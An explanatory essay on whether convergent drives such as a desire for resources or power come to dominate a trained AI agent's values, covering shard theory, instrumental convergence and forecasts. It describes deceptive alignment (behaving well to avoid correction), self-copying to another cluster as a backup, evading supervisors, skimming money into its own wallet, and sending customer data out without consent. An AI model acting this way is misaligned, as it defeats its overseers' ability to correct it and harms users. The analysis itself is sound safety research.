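# Whether instrumentally useful drives come to dominate a learned agent's motivations

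## How a trained agent could come to want power for its own sake

Artificial agents that learn by trial and error acquire tendencies as well as skills. An agent trained to write software or run errands on the web, for example, may develop a lasting preference for certain kinds of outcome. A disposition like this, which is acquired in training and steers the agent's choices, is a learned value. Money, computing power, information and staying switched on help with almost any task, and a learned value that favors one of them is a convergent drive. AI safety researchers disagree about whether convergent drives, once an agent has them, would prevail over all its other learned values.

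Whether one drive comes to dominate an agent's motivations matters to anyone who hopes that training can give an AI system some decent values, even if not exactly the right ones. Shard theory, a research programme on how reward shapes values, offers one version of that hope. In *Shard Theory*, David Udell (2022) argued that a trained agent will hold many values side by side, and that if a few of them are human values, even their small share of influence over the future would be worth a great deal. The human values would lose that share if another drive outgrew all the rest.

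### Reinforcement and credit assignment

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a reward signal scores the result, and a training algorithm makes well-scored behaviour more likely. When the agent is a neural network, the algorithm does this by adjusting the numerical weights that turn the network's inputs into actions. Many algorithms use a quantity called the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the reward it can expect in s on average, given how it usually behaves there. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes that action more probable in situations like s, and if it is negative, less probable. Training therefore strengthens whatever inside the network produced a better result than usual.

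Rewards tend to arrive only after many actions, so the algorithm has to determine which ones contributed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes this credit assignment problem as learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience.

The usual methods of assigning credit in language models are imprecise. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit. This approximation is tolerable for a short answer but poor for an agent working on a software task, which took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on average in one set-up that Zhang cites. In a failed run, a bad step on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of good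 steps after it. A successful run likewise strengthens everything the agent did, including steps that contributed nothing.

Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit, many of them much more precise than this, but precision alone can't solve every problem. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines the agent's situation, the agent always takes one action on heads and another on tails, and it always succeeds. The record then has no case of the agent taking the heads action on tails or the tails action on heads. Zhang proves that this record is equally consistent with the heads action being better or worse on average than the tails action.

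When training assigns credit imprecisely, it can strengthen traits that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a very simple policy, a table of probabilities over a finite set of actions. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. The actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but was not part of the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. These changes matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which selection changes a trait's average in proportion to the trait's covariance with success. If no action displayed a trait, its frequency could not change. The experiment shows that a tendency to gather resources could spread even if the reward function does not include resources, as long as the agent sometimes displays the tendency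 and does better when it does. It does not show a value forming, because a table of probabilities has no wants.

### Values that switch on in context

Shard theory explains values in terms of this machinery, and Udell introduces it with the example of a baby and a lollipop. On this account, most of a newborn's cortex starts out running random computations, which produce random movements. Eventually a lollipop lands on the baby's tongue, and the sugar triggers an innate reward circuit. The circuit can't detect lollipops, so it can apply only a crude rule, such as strengthening whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds but not just before that. One of those computations happened to respond to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field by moving the hand toward it. The next time a red disk appears, that computation is more likely to run, and if sugar follows again, the circuit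 strengthens it further.

The same burst of reward also strengthens many random twitches. Twitches do not reliably lead to sugar, so later rewards don't strengthen them further, and Udell expects them to survive as tics at most. Useful steps join into chains. If loud crying brings a red disk within reach, credit assignment strengthens the crying along with the reaching. A shard is a learned computation like this that influences decisions when certain contexts activate it. Udell calls the reaching reflex alone a subshard, and a typical shard links many subshards. As the child grows, its shards draw on a richer model of the world and respond to a wider range of cues.

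A value of this sort affects behavior only when something activates it, so the lollipop shard has no effect at bath time. Shard theorists expect many learned values to be context-bound, active only in situations that resemble the ones in which reward built them. But the theory also allows for broad shards. A computation that led to reward in the kitchen, the bath and the playground would grow stronger in all three places and come to respond to cues from each. It differs from the lollipop shard in breadth of reinforcement, meaning the number and variety of training contexts in which a disposition earns reward. Convergent drives are the obvious candidates for very broad reinforcement, and critics of shard theory's optimism begin their argument there. Defenders of that optimism put more weight on Udell's suggestion that sophisticated shards bargain with one another.

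Udell thought the theory would probably not pan out, and admitted a gap that bears directly on convergent drives. People get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, but an innate reward circuit should keep assigning credit as crudely as ever. If a capable learner can improve its own credit assignment, it will strengthen fewer of the steps that merely accompanied success. An explanation that relies on crude credit assignment would then describe the learner's early training better than its later training.

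### Wanting as a means and wanting for its own sake

Philosophers call a desire intrinsic when its object matters to the person at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental when the object matters as a means to something else. One desire can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. In ordinary usage, "instrumental" means merely instrumental, and such a desire lapses once its object stops being useful.

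The two kinds of desire can also have different origins. Reasoning produces instrumental desires. Someone who wants a thing and concludes that some step would make it more likely comes to want that step. In a rational person, the strength of this new desire increases with how much they want the thing and how useful the step seems. How people acquire new intrinsic desires is much more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Timothy Schroeder with the proposal that learning from reward can produce them without any reasoning. On this account, a small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. The learning that follows each satisfaction leads the child to want her presence for its own sake, whether or not the child understands that she is useful. If Schroeder is right about children, something similar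 might happen in an artificial agent that regularly gained money or computing power before receiving reward.

### Two routes to power-seeking

The older case for expecting AI systems to seek power relies on reasoning alone. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted those tendencies. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't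 value survival itself.

Other philosophers have since narrowed the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a useful thing may not be worth what it takes to get it, and finds that rationality would bias an agent with randomly chosen desires only toward leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires and having more choices later. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that power is in some sense a convergent goal, but shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, so the thesis predicts little except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents may decline to pursue even what would help them, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe. For example, someone with plenty of uses for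 money may refuse to rob a bank out of concern for other people and the law.

All of this concerns an agent that works out that power would serve its goals. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower can sometimes resist. He remarks that nobody would normally say people have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them serves almost everyone's goals.

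Power-seeking by the other route is much more like an urge. Gaining resources or control goes along with success in training, so training strengthens the agent's urge to gain them. Afterwards, the urge operates whether or not they serve anything else the agent wants. People who ask whether convergent drives come to dominate a learned agent are asking about this route.

The two routes lead to different behaviour when power stops being useful. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a task might be offered a thousand extra processors that would take an hour to set up. It will turn them down if it seeks power only when it calculates that power would help with the task, but accept them if training has given it a strong enough desire for power itself.

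The philosophers' objections have less force against the trained pull toward power. Gallow and Tarsney ask what a rational agent with unknown goals would choose, whereas the trained pull depends on what earned reward in the tasks the trainers set. It could therefore arise even if power were useless for most conceivable goals, and it might not arise if those tasks seldom rewarded power. Gallow's point about the drawbacks of seeking power still applies in a changed form, since an agent that wastes time hoarding will score worse, and training will then weaken the hoarding.

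In practice the routes can be hard to tell apart. An agent with limited time cannot work out on every occasion why a reserve might be useful, so it may make a habit of keeping something spare with no particular use in mind. This is ordinary prudence, like buying insurance, and is poor evidence that the agent values resources for themselves. Better evidence would come from watching whether the agent drops the habit when it can plainly see that keeping a reserve no longer serves any purpose.

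### Three meanings of "dominate"

People who disagree about whether a drive would "dominate" sometimes mean different things by the word. Suppose an agent runs a small hardware shop. Its trainers rewarded it for monthly profit and good customer ratings, and it learned both to save money and to treat customers fairly.

A drive can dominate in the sense that it affects more of an agent's ordinary choices than any other drive. Saving affects how much stock the agent orders, which supplier it uses, when it repairs the roof and how late it keeps the lights on. Fairness matters mainly when it serves customers. If saving affects ninety of the week's hundred decisions and fairness affects fifteen, saving dominates by this measure. But at least five decisions must involve both, and the agent might choose fairness to the customer whenever the two conflict.

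A drive can also dominate by winning when values conflict in a new situation. This is close to the usual philosophical account of desire strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the stronger of two desires as the one an agent is disposed to act on, other things being equal, when it believes it could satisfy either but not both. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a faulty drill, something that never happened in training, and a customer asks the shop for a refund. If the money has to come out of the till, an agent that refuses has put saving above fairness, but perhaps only to keep the shop in business. Now suppose the manufacturer has given the shop a credit to cover refunds, and the credit lapses at closing time, so the shop gains nothing by holding on to it. An agent that still refuses has a drive that overrides its other values even when it no longer serves them. Such a drive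 would be dangerous in an AI system that controlled more than a shop's money.

Finally, a drive can dominate by surviving reflection, the agent's examination and revision of its own values, while other values drop out. The owner asks the agent to write the rules it will follow in running the shop. After reviewing its habits, the agent may conclude that saving was only a way to keep the shop going, and write that it should hold three months' rent in reserve and spend the rest where it does some good. Or it may conclude that fairness was only a way to get good ratings, and stop treating tourists fairly because they never leave ratings. The outcome depends largely on whether it regards saving or fairness as an end in itself. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from alteration but will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more.

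A single agent can show one of these outcomes without the other. It might refuse the refund in the afternoon, then remove its own stinginess when it revises the rules that evening. Or it might pay every refund this year, then remove fairness from next year's rules. Counting its thrifty decisions for a week beforehand would give a researcher little warning of either revision.

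## The case that widely useful drives win out

People who expect convergent drives to win out first argue that these drives are reinforced in a wider range of situations. A preference for having spare money can earn reward in thousands of training tasks, while a preference for a particular way of booking freight can do so only when the agent books freight.

In the first version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (August 2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued that the goals that generalize most robustly are those that training reinforces across a broad range of environments. A goal generalizes when the agent keeps pursuing it in situations unlike those in training. For example, an agent that moves from freight to hospital work will have no use for its freight goals, but it can still pursue money and information.

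Ngo and colleagues sorted the goals that could earn reward across many tasks into three categories. The first contains goals that people want an agent to have, such as obedience and honesty. The second contains goals about the supervision itself, such as getting the highest score from the human who marks the work. The third contains convergent drives, which are goals that are useful in many environments, such as curiosity and making money.

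Engineers sometimes reward an agent directly for exploring, but Ngo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that agents may come to value curiosity, or empowerment (roughly, the ability to affect what happens next), without any such reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for opening a locked door, training still strengthens the habit of opening every drawer, because that habit helps the agent find the key more often. The hitchhiking experiment with a table of probabilities produced the same effect on a tiny scale. In another footnote, they add that goals an agent learns early may stay strong. This would help preserve a desire for resources that the agent learned early, but it would also help preserve an early desire to be honest.

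### Why decent goals might fall behind

Trainers can try to reward honesty in every task, so being rewarded across many tasks does not by itself favour widely useful drives over honesty. Ngo and colleagues expect honesty to fall behind because supervisors make mistakes. In one of their examples, an AI rewarded for novel scientific findings may score best by searching its data for chance patterns or by falsifying results. An honest agent will pass up that reward, so training favours the less honest agent wherever the scoring has a flaw of this kind.

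They expect the problem to get worse once agents have situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about their own situation. Such an agent knows that it is an AI in training and what its supervisors look for, so it can work out which lapses they would miss. Penalties for the lapses they do catch may then teach it to be more careful not to get caught.

Ngo and colleagues write that training will reinforce goals about the supervision, such as getting a high score, more consistently than any others, because an agent that wants a high score never passes up a chance to get one. If the most consistently reinforced goal always became dominant, reward-seeking would rank ahead of a love of money or knowledge.

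Convergent drives survive in their account for a different reason. A wish to make money does not naturally end with a task. An agent that wants money in the long run, and understands how training works, has a reason to behave well for now. People may deploy more copies of an agent they trust, and training is less likely to alter the goals of an agent that scores well. Researchers call this strategy deceptive alignment. An agent that wanted as many resources as possible immediately would fare worse, because it would grab them openly and training would penalize it.

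Deceptive alignment would protect a convergent drive from correction, but it would protect any other long-term goal equally well, including a wish to cover the Sahara with forest. It could therefore explain how an existing drive might last, but it is no reason to think the drive would be stronger than the agent's other values.

Ngo and colleagues also argue that goals grow in scope as agents become too capable for people to supervise. A goal such as understanding the world has no natural stopping point, and they see little reason to expect an agent to learn a bounded version, in which it seeks a few new experiences and then stops. Human goals have also grown in scope, since humans evolved to care about small groups in small territories and some now make plans for other planets.

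Rules such as obedience are harder to extend in this way, because a capable agent will keep finding ways around a rule, and the rule has to block all of them. An agent that must obey people could learn to talk them into giving the orders it prefers, much as an adult could persuade a child to eat something poisonous. At this stage the agent can have both reasons to gain power and a trained taste for it, and a decent value would have to outweigh both.

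### From finishing tasks to wanting power

Some researchers close to shard theory have described how an ordinary working agent could acquire a taste for power without having any long-term goal. Their argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
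3. Many tasks involve gaining some form of power, such as money, access or computing time.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by gaining it.
5. Training will therefore reinforce, over and over, the actions by which the AI gained power.
6. The computations that training strengthens in this way will put a priority on gaining power for the AI itself, and not just for the user.

The conclusion is that the AI will seek power for itself when it can. The sixth premise has two versions, a weaker one in which there is "a decent chance" that the strengthened computations have this priority and a stronger one in which they "likely" do. The strength of the conclusion depends on which version is used. A decent chance would be enough to justify precautions, but most agents might still never acquire the drive.

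The sixth premise rests on a problem with feedback. Suppose a user asks an agent to run an experiment that needs forty processors, and the agent requests them and finishes the job. It may have wanted the processors only to finish the job, or it may have wanted them for their own sake. Both motives lead to the same steps and the same result, so a supervisor will reward the agent in either case, even after reading through every step. Training could therefore strengthen either motive. Proponents of the argument hope to solve this with feedback that depends on the network's internal activity, which might differ between the two motives even when the actions do not.

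This reasoning shows that ordinary feedback may fail to prevent a selfish motive, but not that training would favor one. A trainer who can't tell two motives apart has no grounds for assuming that the worse one will win out, unless something else about training makes it more likely.

A mild drive for resources would look like a series of small errors. An agent might reserve more computing time than an experiment needs, "just in case". It might bargain so hard to raise this month's revenue that suppliers stop dealing with it. While earning money online for its user, it might move a little into its own wallet. Either of the first two could be an innocent mistake, and only a pattern of acquiring more resources would suggest a drive.

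In the strong form of the argument, an agent copies itself to another cluster of computers in case something happens to the original. It may explain that its present set-up could be interrupted and that a small backup would help it serve the user better. The agent might even believe this, as people do when they engage in motivated reasoning, so questioning it about its motives might reveal nothing. It need not be plotting anything, and it might care a good deal about its user. Proponents therefore predict that agents will be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that they will seek power in unfamiliar settings without any larger plan. Sceptics reply that a sensible agent would behave this way in any case.

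The same researchers compare the drive with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. People train chatbots to produce answers that human raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Chatbots easily produce such answers, and training reinforces agreement across many conversations. The resulting chatbot echoes a user's opinions as well as answering the question. Ngo and colleagues note that language models trained on human feedback match their answers to a supervisor's stated views, and that this behaviour emerges as models get larger.

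Sycophancy is good evidence that training can spread an unwanted tendency across many contexts when it helps in all of them. But training rewards sycophancy much more directly than power-seeking. Agreement pleases the rater immediately, whereas spare processors take time and money to acquire and help only if the agent later needs them. Sycophancy also leaves much of a chatbot's other behaviour intact. For example, a chatbot that praises a bad poem will usually still correct the spelling. If power-seeking followed the same pattern, it would be a widespread bias among many other dispositions and would fall well short of dominating them.

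### How one value could starve another

Shard theory, according to summaries of it, offers a further argument: strategic shards will eventually take control of an agent. A strategic shard pursues a particular goal in every context and plans ahead for it, while other shards work more like reflexes. For example, someone's concern for their health may lead them to take a route home that avoids the sweet shop. Because they never see the sweets, their wish for sweets never becomes active and isn't reinforced further.

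Training, meanwhile, keeps reinforcing the concern for health. If the agent's chance of following a shard depends on that shard's strength relative to the others, a shard whose strength stays the same will lose influence as others grow stronger. Regularization, a family of training techniques that discourage needless complexity in a network, may speed this up by removing circuits that no longer contribute anything.

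The agent that runs the hardware shop could sideline fairness in this way if its drive to save became strategic and led it to move all refunds to a web form that another program handles. It would no longer meet customers with faulty drills, so its fairness would seldom become active or earn reward. The drive to save would prevail without ever overriding fairness in a direct conflict, and an early test that put the two in conflict might give no warning.

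In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, Kwa (2022) applies similar reasoning to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. If the corrigibility shard activates only in response to certain observations, it may not activate in an unfamiliar situation that lacks them. If training limits that shard's intelligence while shards with other goals keep getting smarter, the corrigibility shard will eventually lose influence over the agent. And if a shard does nothing to prevent changes to its goals, the agent may end up with different ones.

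So the objection to hopeful accounts of learned values comes from within shard theory as well as from its critics. However, the starvation argument favours strategic values in general, and these can include decent ones, such as the concern for health in the sweet shop example. Convergent drives would dominate only if they had some special advantage, and the usual suggestion is that strategic shards that care about gaining power will win a competition for control. Starvation also requires continued training. An agent that has finished training might neglect fairness for years and still value it just as strongly when a customer turns up with a faulty drill.

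Kwa doubts that competition between shards fully explains how values form. Kwa's own concern for animals came partly from the surrounding culture, partly from noticing that animal suffering resembles human suffering, and partly from going vegan for a month. If reasoning and deliberate experiments can change an agent's values, then how much reinforcement each value has received won't reliably predict which values prevail.

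### How a subgoal could become a final goal

The difficulty with feedback does not explain why training would select for an agent that wants power for itself. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) offers an answer based on the effort that thinking takes. Its subject is Agent-3, an imagined AI that can do the work of a research engineer and runs as 200,000 copies inside the company that made it. Agent-3 first learns to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Its makers then train it on long tasks that it must do alone, and it learns that a good assistant needs information, resources and the favour of various people.

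At first, Agent-3 derives each of these subgoals from the goal of being helpful. That reasoning uses computation and occasionally gets in the way. Training gradually reduces it, until the agent pursues resources without considering what they are for. Kokotajlo considers the subgoal a final goal at that point, though he allows that the change might be partial, with the agent pursuing resources for their own sake in a growing range of circumstances.

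This story explains why training would favor the direct pull, which takes less computation. But an agent can stop thinking about the purpose of an action and still have that purpose. A commuter who no longer thinks about why she turns left at the church still wants to get to work, and she will turn right if the office moves. Agent-3 might likewise stop accumulating resources once they were plainly useless.

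Kokotajlo's description of the training also strengthens the argument from breadth. The company writes down the principles it wants Agent-3 to follow, and other AI systems use them to score its behaviour. But these principles matter mainly in a small portion of the tasks, such as chatbot conversations and harmful requests, and often have little bearing on programming, research or ordinary computer use. The company devotes about 95% of its research effort and experimental computing to making the AI more capable. In such training, honesty might earn reward in a few kinds of task, while information and resources would be useful in nearly all of them.

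Kokotajlo lists curiosity, a drive to accumulate resources and even something like boredom as convergent goals that an AI might come to hold as final goals. Boredom would be useful because highly repetitive situations are often traps. He supports the idea by observing that all of these goals help an agent earn reward in a broad range of environments. He also gives two reasons for doubt. Convergent goals are a rather specific subset of the things that might correlate with reward, and the developers' intended goals would also lead to high reward in training, so the AI might learn those instead.

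### Compromises between goals, and what the forecasters expected

An agent that values resources for their own sake might also have other values, and the *AI Goals Forecast* distinguishes two ways of combining them. In a weighted compromise, the agent cares about several goals at once and trades them off against each other. Kokotajlo compares this to a person who gives 10% of their income to charity and spends dozens of hours a year choosing where it should go. In an if-else compromise, the agent pursues one goal in some circumstances and another the rest of the time. His example is a person who thinks only about their career until they see a child drowning in a pond, and then makes large sacrifices to help.

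A convergent drive fits easily into an if-else compromise. Kokotajlo imagines an agent with a strong bias toward keeping its options open. Officially, the bias is only a rule of thumb that has proved useful for the agent's stated goals. In practice, the agent gathers options and resources unless doing so obviously conflicts with those goals. This drive would dominate in the sense of shaping most of the agent's choices, but the stated goals would prevail in every conflict the agent recognized.

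Much then depends on which conflicts the agent recognizes. Kokotajlo expects training to encourage convenient interpretations. An agent that must be honest may settle on a looser idea of honesty if the strict one keeps lowering its reward. It may also learn not to dwell on certain questions, like an employee who stays out of office politics because disagreeing with the boss has always been unpleasant. The wording of its principles would stay the same, but they would override its appetite for resources less often.

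Kokotajlo and two colleagues also estimated the probability that Agent-3 would have various kinds of goals. For "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals", Kokotajlo gave 50%, and the colleagues gave 80% and 50%. A proxy is anything that correlates with reward in training but may not elsewhere. For example, an AI trained on thousands of video games might want to make score counters go up, and a counter in its office chat program would then distract it from its work. Because the category combines proxies with instrumentally convergent goals, a forecaster who expected an obsession with score counters and no interest in resources could have given the same probability as one who expected the opposite.

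Each number is the forecaster's probability that the category will feature prominently in a true account of the goals behind Agent-3's behaviour. Several goals can be prominent at once, so the probabilities can add up to more than 100%. The forecaster who gave 80% to proxies and convergent goals also gave 90% to a catch-all category of other goals. Kokotajlo gave 70% to a distorted version of the written principles or the developers' intentions, more than he gave to proxies and convergent goals.

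These figures therefore don't give a probability for convergent drives alone, or for those drives prevailing over everything else. The forecasters mostly expected a mixture. They gave 80%, 90% and 80% to some kind of if-else compromise, and 40%, 90% and 80% to a weighted compromise. Kokotajlo describes the group as extremely uncertain, and the numbers are guesses about an imagined system. They do show that three people who had thought hard about the question took final goals of this general sort seriously.

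### The steps the argument needs

The full argument has to establish four things about a trained agent, each of which could be false even if the ones before it are true:

- **Reinforcement in many contexts.** Gaining resources, information or control must raise the agent's score in a large share of its training tasks, after allowing for the time and money it costs. Tasks with fixed budgets and short deadlines might seldom reward it.
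- **One shared drive.** Training must build a single disposition out of these successes. An agent could instead learn to reserve processors when it runs experiments, save cash when it trades and ask questions when it deals with customers, with nothing to connect the three habits. Each would then have only the reinforcement from its own kind of task.
- **Value for its own sake.** The agent must want resources even when it can see that they serve none of its other goals. Otherwise the drive will give way whenever it gets in the way of what the agent cares about.
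- **Greater strength than its rivals.** The drive must prevail when it conflicts with honesty, fairness or whatever else the agent has learned to value, or must keep such conflicts from arising. Frequent reward might make a drive strong, or it might only make the agent apply it in more places.

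## The case that context-bound values hold such drives in check

A defender of learned values can accept that training rewards a desire for resources in almost every task, but deny that this desire would override everything else the agent cares about. There are four arguments for this position. An agent may foresee that one of its values is about to dominate the others, and prevent it. A context-bound value may be strong enough to win in the situations it concerns, even if it matters little elsewhere. Training penalizes an agent that gathers more than it can use. And people, who also learn from reward and find money useful for nearly everything, usually continue to care about many things.

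### Foreseeing a change of values

*Shard Theory* gives the example of a student with an offer from a law school that leads to highly paid work at big firms. She has noticed an egotistical streak in herself and dislikes it. The school, and later a firm, would keep rewarding her egotism and so strengthen it. She turns the offer down, although the salary would have helped her other goals. In Udell's account, her other values still have enough influence to keep her away from a place where egotism would overtake them.

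Udell's other example is heroin. Most people avoid it even though they know it would stimulate their reward circuitry enormously. They can see that taking it would build up a craving, and that a life organized around the craving would serve nothing else they care about.

Udell describes this as negotiation, with large shards scheming against one another. One reader objected that such descriptions are misleading, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It assumes an agent that can predict how an experience will change it, and whose present values affect whether it goes ahead. If an agent cares about honesty and expects a series of jobs to make it greedy and deceitful, its concern for honesty counts against taking the jobs.

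Bargaining here means that an agent finds a plan that serves two of its values better than open conflict between them would. The agent in the hardware shop could set aside a fixed sum each month for refunds, which would make its costs predictable and still let it treat customers fairly. Udell suggests that an agent whose values were perfectly reconciled in this way would act roughly as if it were maximizing a single blend of them. A convergent drive might make up a large share of that blend without displacing the other values.

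The two examples are weaker evidence for bargaining between separate values than they look. They count against the idea that people simply pursue reward, since heroin offers plenty of it, but another reader of *Shard Theory* pointed out that they fit other explanations as well as they fit bargaining. A person's many learned habits may instead combine into one planner with a single, very complicated goal. That planner would also refuse heroin, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the agent continues to have it. If this explanation is right, people refuse heroin because of a general tendency to preserve their goals, one of the convergent tendencies that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

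Heroin is also easier to refuse than money or computing power. Someone who has never taken it has no craving yet, so all their existing values count against taking it. An artificial agent would start earning reward for gathering resources in its earliest tasks, long before it could predict anything about its own training. By the time it could foresee the drive's growth, the drive would already have some influence over how it responded. Resources also help with almost everything else the agent values, such as fairness, while heroin doesn't help a parent care for their children.

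The law student is a closer comparison, because she gives up something useful. But she could see that the danger lay in one offer and decline it. A convergent drive is reinforced a little in each of thousands of ordinary tasks, so an agent could escape that reinforcement only by refusing ordinary work. During training, it usually can't choose its tasks.

Foresight is also a capability, and an agent can use it to serve any value that can guide its planning. Udell accepts that shards capable of planning will "completely route around" simpler ones that conflict with them. Suppose an agent has a sophisticated drive to become more capable and a concern for honesty that is little more than a reflex against typing false sentences. The agent will mostly use its foresight to serve the drive, and might arrange for somebody else to write the false sentences.

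*Shard Theory* describes a drinker who alternates between carefully avoiding the bar and drinking far too much. While he is away from alcohol, the values that can plan ahead keep him from going near it. Once a drink is in front of him, the desire for alcohol takes over. Foresight restrains a harmful desire here by keeping it inactive, but it could do the same to a decent one, just as the concern for health in the earlier example suppressed the wish for sweets. This method would work poorly against a convergent drive, because an agent can hardly avoid every opportunity to gain money, information or access the way the drinker can avoid a bar by taking another street home.

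Even an agent with excellent foresight might not protect all its dispositions. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, the shard theorist Quintin Pope observes that people want to go on being good but would be content to take a pill that made a different programming language their strongest. He attributes the difference partly to what other people approve of and partly to what people approve of in themselves. An agent would have a reason to resist losing its care with customer records if it regarded that care as part of its character, but not if it regarded it as a habit from an old job.

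### Strength where it counts

Bargaining might not be necessary if a narrow value is strong enough in the situations where it is needed. A surgeon's wish to get home on time affects how she schedules her week, how long she talks to colleagues and which jobs she leaves until tomorrow. Her habit of counting the swabs before she closes a wound affects only a few minutes a day, but it outweighs her wish to go home during those minutes, which are the ones that matter to her patients.

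Suppose that the strongest active value in each situation determines what the agent does. In an invented example, a drive for resources has strength 3 in all of a hundred situations, while a concern for safety has strength 8 in four of them and is inactive in the rest. The drive determines ninety-six choices and the concern determines four, but those may be the only four in which anyone could get hurt. For the drive to determine those choices too, the reward from acting on it in other situations would have to raise its strength in these four above 8.

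A comment under *Shard Theory* cites experiments in which an authoritative man in a lab coat got ordinary people to obey cruel orders. The commenter suggests that deference is strongest in situations like those that reinforced it, such as dealing with people who seem to be doctors. If so, the participants' deference briefly outweighed a reluctance to hurt people that they presumably showed nearly everywhere else. The case supports the claim that a context can make one value overwhelmingly strong, and shows that this value need not be a decent one.

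However, agents often choose a plan in one situation and carry it out in another, so a value that is strong wherever the harm occurs may be inactive when the agent commits to the plan that causes it. The surgeon's habit protects patients because the danger and the cue occur together, at the open wound. If she had decided months earlier to save money by buying swabs that are hard to count, she would have made that decision at a desk, where the cue was absent.

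In Pope's account, human values shape which plans occur to a person at all, and then how the person ranks them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her out. They do not think of an explosion that would throw her body clear, although that would also get her out. An agent that had learned from enough decent examples might likewise never think of a harmful plan. This protection becomes less reliable as the agent searches more widely, because a wide search turns up plans that no ordinary example would have suggested. The agent then has to reject the harmful ones when it ranks its plans, and it can do that only if the relevant value is active.

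### An agent that could copy its users' data

Suppose an agent answers messages for a company that sells hearing aids. In training, reviewers marked it down whenever it pasted a customer's details anywhere outside the company's records, and marked it up when it removed such details from a draft email. It learned to value protecting customer data. Names, addresses and hearing-test results activate this value because they were on the screen when the agent earned the reward. From thousands of other tasks, it also learned to like acquiring better tools.

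The company now asks the agent to halve waiting times within three months. An outside firm offers to train a faster model for it, using four years of customers' conversations. The customers never agreed to this. The agent has to decide whether to send the firm a copy of the conversations.

In the best case, the agent imagines the plan in some detail before choosing it. It thinks of a retired bus driver's message about his hearing loss being stored on another firm's computers. This thought is similar enough to the training cases to activate the value, so the agent ranks the plan lower. The agent might instead ask customers for permission, or make up conversations for the firm to use. It would still get a better tool, so this is the kind of bargain Udell has in mind.

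The agent could instead plan more abstractly on a Monday, with a goal such as "get more training examples", which doesn't resemble a customer's address. It signs the contract, pays a deposit and promises its manager the new model by Friday. On Thursday it opens the file to check the format and sees the names. The value becomes active and may still stop the transfer. But refusing now means losing the deposit and breaking a promise, so the value could be outweighed, even though it would easily have stopped the plan on Monday if it had been active then.

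Or the value may never become active. Suppose the agent tells another program to export a table that it knows only by number, and the program sends the table directly to the firm. The agent never sees a name or address that would activate its concern for customer data. That concern is as strong as ever, and the agent would still refuse to paste an address into an email, so a tester who checked it with such an email would conclude that the value was working.

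In this last case, the agent need not be hostile to the value, and it could make the same mistake without a drive for better tools. But such a drive could make the mistake more common. If training continues, and vaguely worded plans lead to better tools and faster replies, training will strengthen the agent's tendency to word plans vaguely. Kokotajlo describes the same process in suggesting that an agent might learn not to dwell on awkward questions.

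Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* warns of three weaknesses in a corrigibility shard, and they can affect this value too. The table number gave the agent no cue to activate it. If the agent's planning keeps improving but it still thinks of customer data as a list of names and addresses, it will not recognize that a voice recording, or a model trained on private messages, can also expose a customer. Later training for speed might also weaken the value, and the agent would not object if the value is active only when an address is on the screen.

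A value that only prohibits something may be especially likely to stay simple. The baby's liking for lollipops grew by adding steps that led to sugar. But when an agent refrains from pasting an address, nothing further happens, so training has much less to build on. Some shard theorists therefore suggest teaching an agent to want people to be safe, not just to avoid harming them. The hearing-aid agent would then have a reason to ask on Monday where the training examples would come from.

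A value that prompted that question would no longer be narrow, because it would be active during abstract planning, outside the emails in which the agent learned it. The same must be true of the law student's values, since they were active when she read the offer, years before any firm could have rewarded her egotism. The reply therefore works best for values that began in a particular context but are now active outside it.

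A value that extends beyond its original context can also cause problems. Kwa imagines a superintelligent system that acts on a vote between shards pursuing some goal and shards that object to working against humans. As its search for plans grows more powerful, a shrinking proportion of plans may pass the vote, until the system does nothing useful. The hearing-aid agent would reach that point quickly if its value counted against every use of customer data, because it could not read a complaint. Its trainers would penalize the delays, and the penalties would weaken the value. The value therefore has to be broad enough to affect Monday's plan but precise enough to let the agent answer its messages.

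An agent could adopt a general rule so that it doesn't have to rely on the right cue. *Shard Theory* suggests that shards which are good at negotiating will look for a common policy that satisfies each of them in its own contexts. The agent might settle on never letting customer records leave the company's computers. In every case it met in training, that rule protected customers and still left the agent free to acquire tools. But the rule does not cover a case where the company buys its own machines, trains a model on the conversations there, and considers licensing the model to its competitors.

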